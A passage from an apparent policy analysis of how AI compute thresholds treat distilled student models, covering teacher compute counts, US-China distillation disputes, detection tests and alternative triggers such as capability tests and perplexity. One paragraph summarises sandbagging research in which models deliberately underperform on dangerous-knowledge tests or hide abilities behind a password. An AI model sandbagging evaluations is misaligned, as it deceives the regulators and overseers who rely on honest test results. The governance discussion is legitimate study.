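Rules that pass on the teacher's whole count could put far more models over the threshold. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. If the smaller Llama 3.1 models inherited the count of the 405B model that Meta used to improve them, and passed it on to their own modified versions, someone who fine-tuned one of them on a home computer could become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

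A floor would protect such people, but it would also leave out students that were trained with little compute and may be highly capable. To reduce the work of reporting, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer with several variants of one foundation model, each above the threshold, report only the best of them in each six-month period. Applied to students, this would help a large company with a family of similar models, but not a small developer whose only model is a student. A regulator would also have to be sure that the variant with the best overall scores was the most dangerous one.

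Lawmakers could instead vary the duties. A small developer could tell the regulator which teacher it used and what the student can do, and take on the full duties only if the regulator found a reason for concern. This would keep the threshold as a filter, because the first step would place little burden on the developer.

### No known conversion from compute to ability

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher's compute. Erben and colleagues argue that if developers disclosed everything about their auxiliary models, including teachers, regulators could add up the operations but still couldn't say how much a given amount of compute spent on the auxiliary model had improved the main one. Epoch AI likewise concludes that researchers poorly understand how different uses of compute contribute to capability, or how they interact.

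The usual reply is that a compute threshold used as a filter doesn't need an exact conversion between the teacher's compute and the student's. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, still considers compute thresholds useful as a first check for potentially capable models. Leaving the teacher out of the count also assumes a conversion rate, of zero, which is clearly wrong for students like those distilled from R1. Adding the teacher's operations one for one is also a guess, so a full count may not be right either.

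Pistillo and Villalobos cite a measure that addresses the problem more directly. Adjusted compute is the amount that a developer would need to train a model of the same ability from scratch, without reusing another model. If distillation saves a factor of k, then

adjusted compute = k × student's training compute

and dividing the threshold by k has the same effect as multiplying the student's count by k. Their tenfold reduction therefore assumes that k is 10 for every student.

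The evidence they collect allows for very different values of k. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, which gives a k of 2.5. They also cite MiniMA, a small model distilled from a version of Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute used to train that teacher. This would show a k of 50 only if MiniMA were as capable as its teacher. For the student in the worked example, a k of 2.5 gives 6.8 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. A k of 10 gives 2.7 × 10^25, above only the European one, and a k of 50 gives 1.35 × 10^26, above both.

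Experiments could narrow this range for particular methods. A company could train models of several sizes with and without a teacher, then measure how much more compute those without one need to reach the same scores. The answer would depend on the test, as the R1 students' uneven gains in maths and science show. The comparison is also most expensive for large models, which matter most to a regulator.

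## Teachers owned by another company, and how declarations can be checked

A developer that trains a student on the outputs of another company's model usually doesn't know two inputs to the compute formula, the teacher's active parameter count and the number of tokens the teacher was trained on. The developer sees only the teacher's answers and the bill, and leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models. If a rule counts the teacher's forward passes or training, the student's developer can't work out the figure it requires. A regulator may be able to get that figure, but it first has to find out that a teacher was used.

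### Filling in the missing number

The price a developer pays for a teacher's answers puts a rough upper limit on the forward-pass compute used to produce them. At the chip price used earlier, $2 an hour for 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. A developer that pays $1 million therefore receives at most about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the European threshold, unless the teacher's owner sells below cost or has much cheaper chips. The true figure is probably lower, because the price includes the owner's other costs and chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

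The amount spent on a teacher's answers does not limit how much compute could have gone into training the teacher. A million dollars' worth of answers could come from a model trained with 10^25 operations or one trained with 10^27.

The teacher's owner knows the number and, as Erben and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its training compute, training time and energy use, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The student's developer could therefore declare just the teacher's name and the number of tokens it collected, and the AI Office could finish the calculation without revealing the owner's figure to a competitor. Under a derivation rule, the office would only have to confirm that the teacher is above the threshold. Both approaches work for teachers on the EU market, but the office would struggle to get figures for a model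 sold only elsewhere.

Public estimates are a weaker substitute. For a closed model, they rest on guesses about its size and data, which may be good enough to show that it is far above a threshold but not to settle a close case. Open models are easier to estimate because anyone can download the weights and count the parameters. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned its Inkling model partly on outputs of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A regulator could estimate the compute used to generate those outputs from the number of tokens alone.

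A regulator could also set a default value for the teacher's compute, as the Commission already does for companies that modify a model without knowing its original compute. A low default would reward developers for not asking about their teacher. A high default, such as 10^26 operations for any undisclosed commercial model, would need a floor below which it doesn't apply, to protect people who fine-tune small models. Developers should be able to replace the default with a better figure.

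All three solutions depend on the developer disclosing that it used a teacher. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a developer that answers truthfully could also be admitting that it broke a contract.

### The disputes over unauthorised distillation

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of OpenAI and other American companies. Mahmood, testifying before the committee in April, described R1 as the product of the first widely publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek partly addresses the issue in its paper on R1, where it says that it did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last stage of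 pre-training its base model, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from those models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic thought the companies were mainly after programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would make Claude a reward model as well as a teacher. Anthropic called distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objected to competitors using it in violation of its terms.

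In June, Anthropic made a larger claim in a letter to US senators. It attributed nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

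The US government has sided with the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its new flagship, Kimi K3.

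On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies put the scale of the distillation at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) highlights the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. Most compute counts also leave out the compute used to produce such data.

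In Moonshot's best-known reply, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument that Moonshot didn't distill from Fable 5 throughout pre-training. It is weaker against fine-tuning, which can take hours or days, and it doesn't apply to the earlier Claude models in Anthropic's February statement. Several AI experts also objected that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

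*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing had already made the reverse accusation in July, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

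American action since then has concentrated on chips. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Distillation could weaken such controls because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of American models, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. None of these measures requires anyone to add a teacher's compute to a student's count.

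### How much the collected answers contributed

The accusers think the data mattered a lot. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and the September advisory called distillation the core of how the six companies build their models.

Independent analysts are more doubtful. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that concerns were largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of the training process. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude had clearly contributed to the model but was "nothing close to the whole story". He thought the practical performance of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, might be about what one would expect from a Moonshot model of that size.

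The alleged volumes are too small to affect most compute counts. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 29 million alleged exchanges produced 10,000 tokens and that Claude had a trillion active parameters, both deliberately high guesses. The forward passes would take

2 × 10^12 × (2.9 × 10^7 × 10^4) = 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

about 6% of the European threshold. Brand is therefore probably right that distillation is a small part of training, but this says little about its effect. DeepSeek's own students gained a great deal from 800,000 examples, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are 16 times as many. Those students, however, were much smaller models that had not yet had reasoning training. A large model that already reasons well has less to gain from each example.

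Test results give some indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of cybersecurity skills, and that it also lagged in mathematics. This could be a sign of distillation, which passes on some abilities better than others. Moonshot could also have concentrated on the popular benchmarks, with or without a teacher.

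Better evidence would come from developers that lose access to their teacher. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If so, the teacher's outputs mattered enough that losing them helped delay a flagship model. But this claim rests on one anonymous source, and the delay had other causes.

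The collected answers probably improved particular skills, such as programming with tools, more cheaply than the companies could have done alone. They didn't replace the pre-training of very large models. Nobody outside the companies has compared one of these models with a copy trained without the disputed data, so any figure for how much the answers contributed would be a guess.

### What each kind of check can find

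To check either an accusation or a compute declaration, an outsider has to find out what a model learned from. Most methods were designed to confirm the size of one training run, and only some can reveal a teacher.

| Method | What it checks | Can it reveal a teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two compute estimates | The student's declared run | Only if the teacher ran on the same chips |
| Cloud and chip records | Large workloads on known hardware | Sometimes, as an undeclared run |
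| Looking for outliers | Whether ability fits declared compute | It can raise suspicion but can't name one |
| Statistical tests of outputs | Resemblance to a particular teacher | Yes, if the tester suspects the right model |
| Training-data summary | What the provider discloses | Yes, if the provider is truthful |
| Teacher's customer records | Who collected how many answers | Yes, if the teacher is an online service |
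| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Yes |

### Comparing estimates and records

Erben and colleagues would have developers estimate their training compute in two ways and report both. One is the familiar rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens. The other is based on hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

For example, the 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example took 2.7 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. If the developer reports that 2,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, ran for 39 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware estimate is also 2.7 × 10^24. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. The researchers would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. A regulator could also make a third estimate from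 energy use.

If the two estimates agree, that confirms only the run they both cover. Neither estimate changes if the teacher scored the training text on other chips. If the teacher ran on the same 2,000 chips during training, the hardware estimate rises to 1.47 × 10^25, more than five times the other estimate. That gap is too large to be an ordinary error but is below the tenfold limit. A regulator that wanted to find teachers would have to ask about differences smaller than tenfold.

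The comparison also can't detect a developer who invents a consistent set of figures. Cloud companies' billing records can provide an independent upper limit on everything the developer could have run, including a teacher. But the records might not show what the work was for, because a teacher that scores text for a student may look much like a model that serves customers.

A developer can also split work between several cloud companies, or own its data centres. For the about 75% of data centres that are outside Europe, the Commission would need another government's help or the cloud company's consent. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company for records and submit them as proof.

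Records of who owns large clusters could help regulators detect a teacher that its developer never releases. The revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would train the worked example's teacher in about 35 days. If its owner had declared only small students, a regulator would have reason to ask how the cluster was used. These records wouldn't identify a company that buys answers from someone else's teacher, because it doesn't need a large cluster to do so.

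Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors. These logs could expose undeclared runs directly, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available and would need worldwide cooperation.

### Models that perform too well for their compute

Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so a regulator can also use them in reverse. It takes a model's test scores, estimates how much compute a typical model would need to reach them, and divides by the declared figure:

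outlier ratio = compute inferred from performance / declared compute

A ratio far above 1 means that the developer declared too little compute, found a more efficient method or trained the model on a teacher's outputs. Erben and colleagues recommend treating such a ratio as a reason to investigate further, and using the ratio to spot-check models that are supposed to be well below the threshold. The check requires no confidential information.

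Gemma 3 27B is an example of how the method could work. With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference and Chatbot Arena as the test, the ratio is at least 17, because Gemma got the higher rating with a seventeenth of the compute. An investigator would then have found that Google openly described distilling the model. But the ratio would not have shown how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from other improvements.

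Smaller ratios are even harder to interpret. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* repeats Moonshot's claim that changes in architecture, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. In one of the experiments discussed earlier, distillation produced the same 2.5-fold saving. A regulator who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two explanations apart. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three to four times its size, and likewise credits a new design. Reasoning training and practice on the test questions can also raise scores with little extra compute.

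The results also depend on which reference models the regulator uses. Mowshowitz notes that an unofficial estimate of Kimi K3's overall capability put it in line with the trend for Chinese models. If many of those models were distilled from American ones, as the US government alleges, another distilled model will look normal beside them. As distillation becomes more common, this method will find fewer outliers, unless the regulator keeps a reference set of models that it knows were trained without a teacher.

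### Testing whether one model learned from another

Statistical tests look for traces of the teacher in the student's outputs. Some work only if the teacher's owner has already added a watermark to the teacher's text. The watermark is a slight bias in word choice that depends on a secret key, and a student trained on enough of the text may pick up the same bias. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes such a watermark, found no meaningful loss of quality on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in several languages.

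*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's outputs. Roughly, the tester compares how strongly the outputs fit the key the owner used to watermark the teacher with how strongly they fit other keys. If the suspect never learned from the teacher, the real key has no advantage, and its rank among the keys should be random. The share of keys that fit at least as well as the real one serves as a p-value, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance. The researchers tried 100 keys on 65 combinations of model and temperature setting with no connection to the watermarked teacher, and the rate of false accusations matched the rate they had chosen.

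A well-controlled error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are students of the teacher. If the test wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, about 48 models will be falsely flagged, nearly as many as there are real students. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand, only about one will be. A regulator should therefore use a much stricter limit than the 5% common in research, though the test will then miss more real students.

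Other tests work without a watermark. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, fine-tunes some "shadow" models on a particular teacher's reasoning and others independently. It then measures how closely each group follows the teacher's text, for instance by how much probability a model gives to the teacher's exact words. For each audit question i, the tester computes

λ_i = log (probability of the suspect's result if distilled / probability if independent)

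and adds the values up. A high total points to distillation. The totals for distilled and independent models did not overlap at all, which is encouraging. But the tester has to suspect a particular teacher and train the shadow models, and some of the measurements require the suspect's probabilities as well as its text. A commercial model with a different base and several stages of training is likely to be a harder case than the shadows.

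A tester who doesn't know which model was the teacher has to compare several candidates, which raises the chance of a false match. With 20 candidates and a 5% error rate for each independent test, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) corrects its detection test for this and names a teacher only if two different sets of prompts both point to the same one. It also requires the match to exceed a calibrated minimum, because with about 200 prompts, even a negligible resemblance can be statistically significant for models that weren't distilled.

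*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a different kind of test, which estimates whether a particular question was in a student's distillation data. For the set of 1,000 examples collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, the test ranked a question from the set above one from outside it 85.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and five older methods scored between 43% and 47%. An auditor could use the test to check whether a developer had trained on a known dataset, but the result would identify the teacher only if the auditor already knew which model wrote the answers.

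Tests that rely on a model reciting its training text may miss distillation. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a base model that was given the first 60% of problems from the MATH-500 test and completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. DeepSeek trained students from models of this kind on R1's solutions, and those students did so in at most 3.4% of cases. The students may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems while losing the ability to recite them, though the study does not present this as proven.

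A reliable positive result can link a student to a teacher, which may be enough for a derivation rule, but the compute count stays incomplete because the result doesn't give the teacher's training compute or the number of tokens the student learned from. The link may also be accidental, since a base model can learn patterns in another model's output from ordinary web pages. Watermarks are little help when a company distils its own unreleased teacher, because the company has no reason to mark the text or hand over the key.

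### Disclosure, customer records and whistleblowers

The simplest way to learn a teacher's name is to require the developer to give it. The EU already requires this in part, through the public summary of training content. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, a provider must state whether it generated synthetic data for training or had someone else generate it. It must name any general-purpose models on the market used to generate the data and describe any others, including its own unreleased models. The template doesn't cover the teacher's compute. Like the compute rules, it is better suited to a teacher that writes new text than to one that scores existing text.

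If the summary truthfully names the teacher, the AI Office could ask the teacher's owner for the missing figures. A provider that wanted to hide its teacher could leave the name out, and the office would need one of the other methods to detect the omission.

The teacher's owner can supply the most precise evidence. It has records of how many tokens each customer received and knows the model's size, so it can calculate exactly how much compute the forward passes used. Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the accounts from network addresses and details of the requests, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

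These records still have limits as evidence for a regulator. They show that someone collected answers, but training on those answers has to be inferred, even if the inference is strong. The teacher's owner also competes with the company it accuses. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and compare them with the accused company's training data, but the April memo, the July accusations and the September advisory didn't lead to any such public examination. An open teacher may have no customer records, because the student's developer can run the teacher on its own chips.

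Employees can fill some of these gaps. The people who prepare a student's training data know where it came from, and if the teacher never left the company, they may be the only source of information about it available to outsiders. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and Erben and colleagues would extend safe reporting to staff of cloud companies. But employees may have no breach to report. Current European rules don't require a developer to count the compute used to train a separate teacher, so its staff could know all about the teacher and still have no false compute figure to disclose.

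## Triggers that do not depend on the student's compute

A rule that counts the teacher's compute works only if someone finds out that the student had a teacher. Lawmakers could instead base duties on something outsiders can observe without knowing about the teacher, such as the student's abilities, how well it predicts text or the size of its developer. They could also keep counting only the student's compute but lower the threshold.

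Three student models are useful test cases: Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1, and the model that Muennighoff and colleagues, a small research team, fine-tuned on 1,000 answers from Gemini. All three are below the European threshold of 10^25 operations if the teacher's compute is not counted.

### Testing what the student can do

A capability test measures what the student can do, regardless of where the ability came from. DeepSeek's student scored 72.6% on the AIME maths test, while the ordinary chat version of the same base model scored 26.7%. Their compute counts are almost the same, but any pass mark between the two scores would have separated them.

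Automated tests of models this size are cheap. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters answers 10,000 questions and writes 10,000 tokens for each. This takes

2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP,

which costs about $8 at the chip price used earlier, or about $80 if the chips are a tenth as efficient at generating text. The larger expense is in writing good questions and paying biologists or security experts to find out what a model can help someone do over several weeks.

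The main legal drawback is timing. A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will pass the threshold, and a duty to protect the weights would begin only after a thief could have taken them. Timing matters less for a student that gains its abilities in a few hours of fine-tuning, because the developer can test it before and after with little delay.

A fixed pass mark also goes out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge: GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A law that set its pass mark on MMLU in 2020 would soon have covered every serious language model.

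The choice of test matters even more for distilled models, because their gains are uneven. DeepSeek's smallest student would exceed a threshold based on maths, since it beat GPT-4o on the AIME maths exam, but it did worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. Kimi K3 came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but fell far behind them in a British test of cybersecurity skills. A regulator worried about biological weapons and computer attacks would need a separate test for each.

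A low score can also mean that the tester didn't get the best out of the model, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues raised a model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50% with about seven chip-hours of fine-tuning, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. A regulator that tested only the chat version would have greatly underestimated what anyone who downloaded the weights could do with them. Epoch AI adds that tools can raise performance without further training, as when Claude Code gives Anthropic's model access to external tools and databases. A fair test of an open model would therefore include tools and some cheap fine-tuning.

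The model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell while their general scores held up. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide such knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. A developer who wanted to keep a student unregulated could do the same. A tester may be able to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, but would need the weights or the developer's cooperation.

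Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argued in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected. Sixteen companies had signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and such commitments depend on accurate tests. The problems all make passing a test stronger evidence than failing it. A student that does well on questions it can't have seen in training has the ability, but one that does badly may still have it. A capability trigger is therefore better at bringing models under the law than at exempting them.

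### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of on particular models or uses. A law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a set amount. Regulators would then supervise the company's conduct as a whole, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations, because lawmakers could then avoid defining exactly which kinds of compute count.

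This would handle a large company's own student models well. Google would have duties for Gemma 3 27B however little compute its training took, and it would gain nothing by dividing the work between a teacher and a student. It would also have duties for a teacher it never released, a case that European law leaves unclear. The frontier laws in California and New York lack this advantage because they cover the company but place duties only on its largest models.

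Muennighoff and colleagues would fall outside such a law, and so would a start-up that distilled a competitor's flagship model. A spending test has the same weakness as a compute count because both measure what a developer put in, and distillation lets one developer benefit from what another has spent. At the prices used earlier, the teacher in the worked example costs about $167 million to train and the student about $3.8 million. If the law covered companies that spent more than $1 billion a year, a company that had made only the student would be far below the limit.

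Revenue, which the state laws already use for some duties, is a worse guide than spending. A young laboratory may spend billions on research before it sells anything. A large retailer has high revenue but may never train a dangerous model, so a revenue test needs a second condition about AI development. Spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but companies can classify costs in different ways. They can also move a project into a subsidiary, so the law would have to add up spending across a corporate group.

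The cost of compliance falls on the companies that can best afford it, and they know in advance that the law applies. But they may have to follow procedures even for small models that pose no serious risk. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by having a company assess its whole family of students together and run closer tests only on those that stand out.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

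In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki wanted developers to compare how well their models predict such data and to use the results in shared safety standards.

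The measure is loss on text that the model has not seen. For a text of n tokens, let p(x_i) be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Then

L = −(1/n) × Σ_i log p(x_i)

perplexity = exp(L)

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

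OpenAI published figures for 13 base models, which are models before post-training. It measured all of them on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68.

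Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. Loss suits this purpose better than compute because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

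Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supported publishing such figures but noted that they are hard to compare between companies. Models that split text into different tokens can make different numbers of predictions for the same passage. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes corrects for this, but differences in training data remain. A regulator would also need private test text and access to the models' probabilities.

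### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from that training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal losses but combined capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable.

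Kaplan also objected that a developer can easily make the loss look worse. One simple way is to flatten the model's probabilities before reporting them. In the earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the probability of the top token from 87% to 67%. If that token is correct, the loss at that position rises from 0.14 to 0.41, yet the model still ranks the tokens in the same order and can give the same answers. A regulator with the weights could undo this by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest loss, but subtler changes would be harder to reverse.

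His last objection was that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn behaviour their developers didn't intend. He would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

An experiment on open models suggests how much progress a limit on loss would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, from each base model's log-perplexity and each model's release date. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was nearly the same for code and web text.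 Ivanov cautions that it may not carry over to closed models, particularly if a limit forced companies to put all their effort into post-training.

### Whether loss would register a student's abilities

Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing limits for leading laboratories. How loss would work as a legal trigger for distilled students is inferred from the distillation experiments.

Loss would probably reflect much of what a student learns during pre-training. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student's loss depended on the teacher's loss, so the effect of a good teacher would show in the student's loss even if the teacher's compute didn't count. The effect of pruning is larger, since Nvidia's pruned students reached a far lower loss than a model of the same shape that started from random weights. A regulator could have used loss to tell these models apart without knowing that one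 had been pruned from a larger model. Loss may understate the benefit of distillation, since Lu and Liu found that it helped more on unfamiliar text and practical tasks than on text like the training data.

A trigger based on the base model's loss would not detect what a student learns from a teacher after pre-training. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning and the version it distilled from R1 all share one base model, so they have the same base-model loss despite large differences in their AIME scores. A compute count would barely distinguish them either.

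Measuring the finished student's loss instead might not help. Fine-tuning on long, carefully chosen solutions makes a model better at writing such solutions, but it may also make the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so its loss on that text could rise as its ability improved. Loss on worked solutions would track ability more closely, but the regulator might as well test whether the model can solve the problems.

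Under the formula by Busbridge and colleagues, a student's loss stays above its teacher's, so a loss limit that the best models are only just reaching would rarely apply to a student. A legal trigger for students would have to be set at a much higher loss, near that of models trained without a teacher using about 10^25 operations. Such a trigger would suit Gemma 3 27B but would do little about the other two test cases. Kaplan's suggestion of tracking overall capability after training would be more useful for them.

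### Lowering or updating the threshold

A lower threshold would need no new measure and would catch students like the one in the worked example, which took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train, but it would also cover many other models.

Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Their central forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. They give no comparable forecast for 10^24, but one can estimate it from the pattern in their data. Each year, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total, and since each also needed ten times as much, every tenfold band of size should contain about the same number of models. The band between 10^25 and 10^26 should contain 165 − 81 = 84 models by the end of 2028, so a threshold of 10^24 would add about 84 more and cover about 250.

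| Threshold | Models covered | Covers the example student? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 81 by end of 2028 (range 45 to 148) | No |
| 10^25 | 165 by end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) | No |
| 10^24 | about 250 by end of 2028, by extension | Yes |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 14 to 16 a year (range 6 to 35) | No |

The figure of 250 is probably too low. The forecast uses a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, and it leaves out modified versions of existing models, though it does include models that their developers offer only outside Europe or the United States. Even so, lowering the European threshold tenfold would increase the number of models covered by only about half. The heavier burden would fall on smaller developers, and many of the added models would have had no teacher and no unusual abilities.

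Regular updates usually raise a threshold. Setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady, at about 15 new models a year. But if the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, more than 18 times the example student's training compute. Students would fall further below the threshold each time it rose.

Recent information from Anthropic makes even the upper thresholds look less secure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese AI news site, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Better training methods of any kind could explain this, so it isn't evidence of distillation. But if his figures cover everything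 the state laws count, most of the 2026 Claude models are not legally "frontier models" in California or New York. The forecast for 10^26 may also be too high if other companies have become similarly efficient.

### Whether to keep compute thresholds

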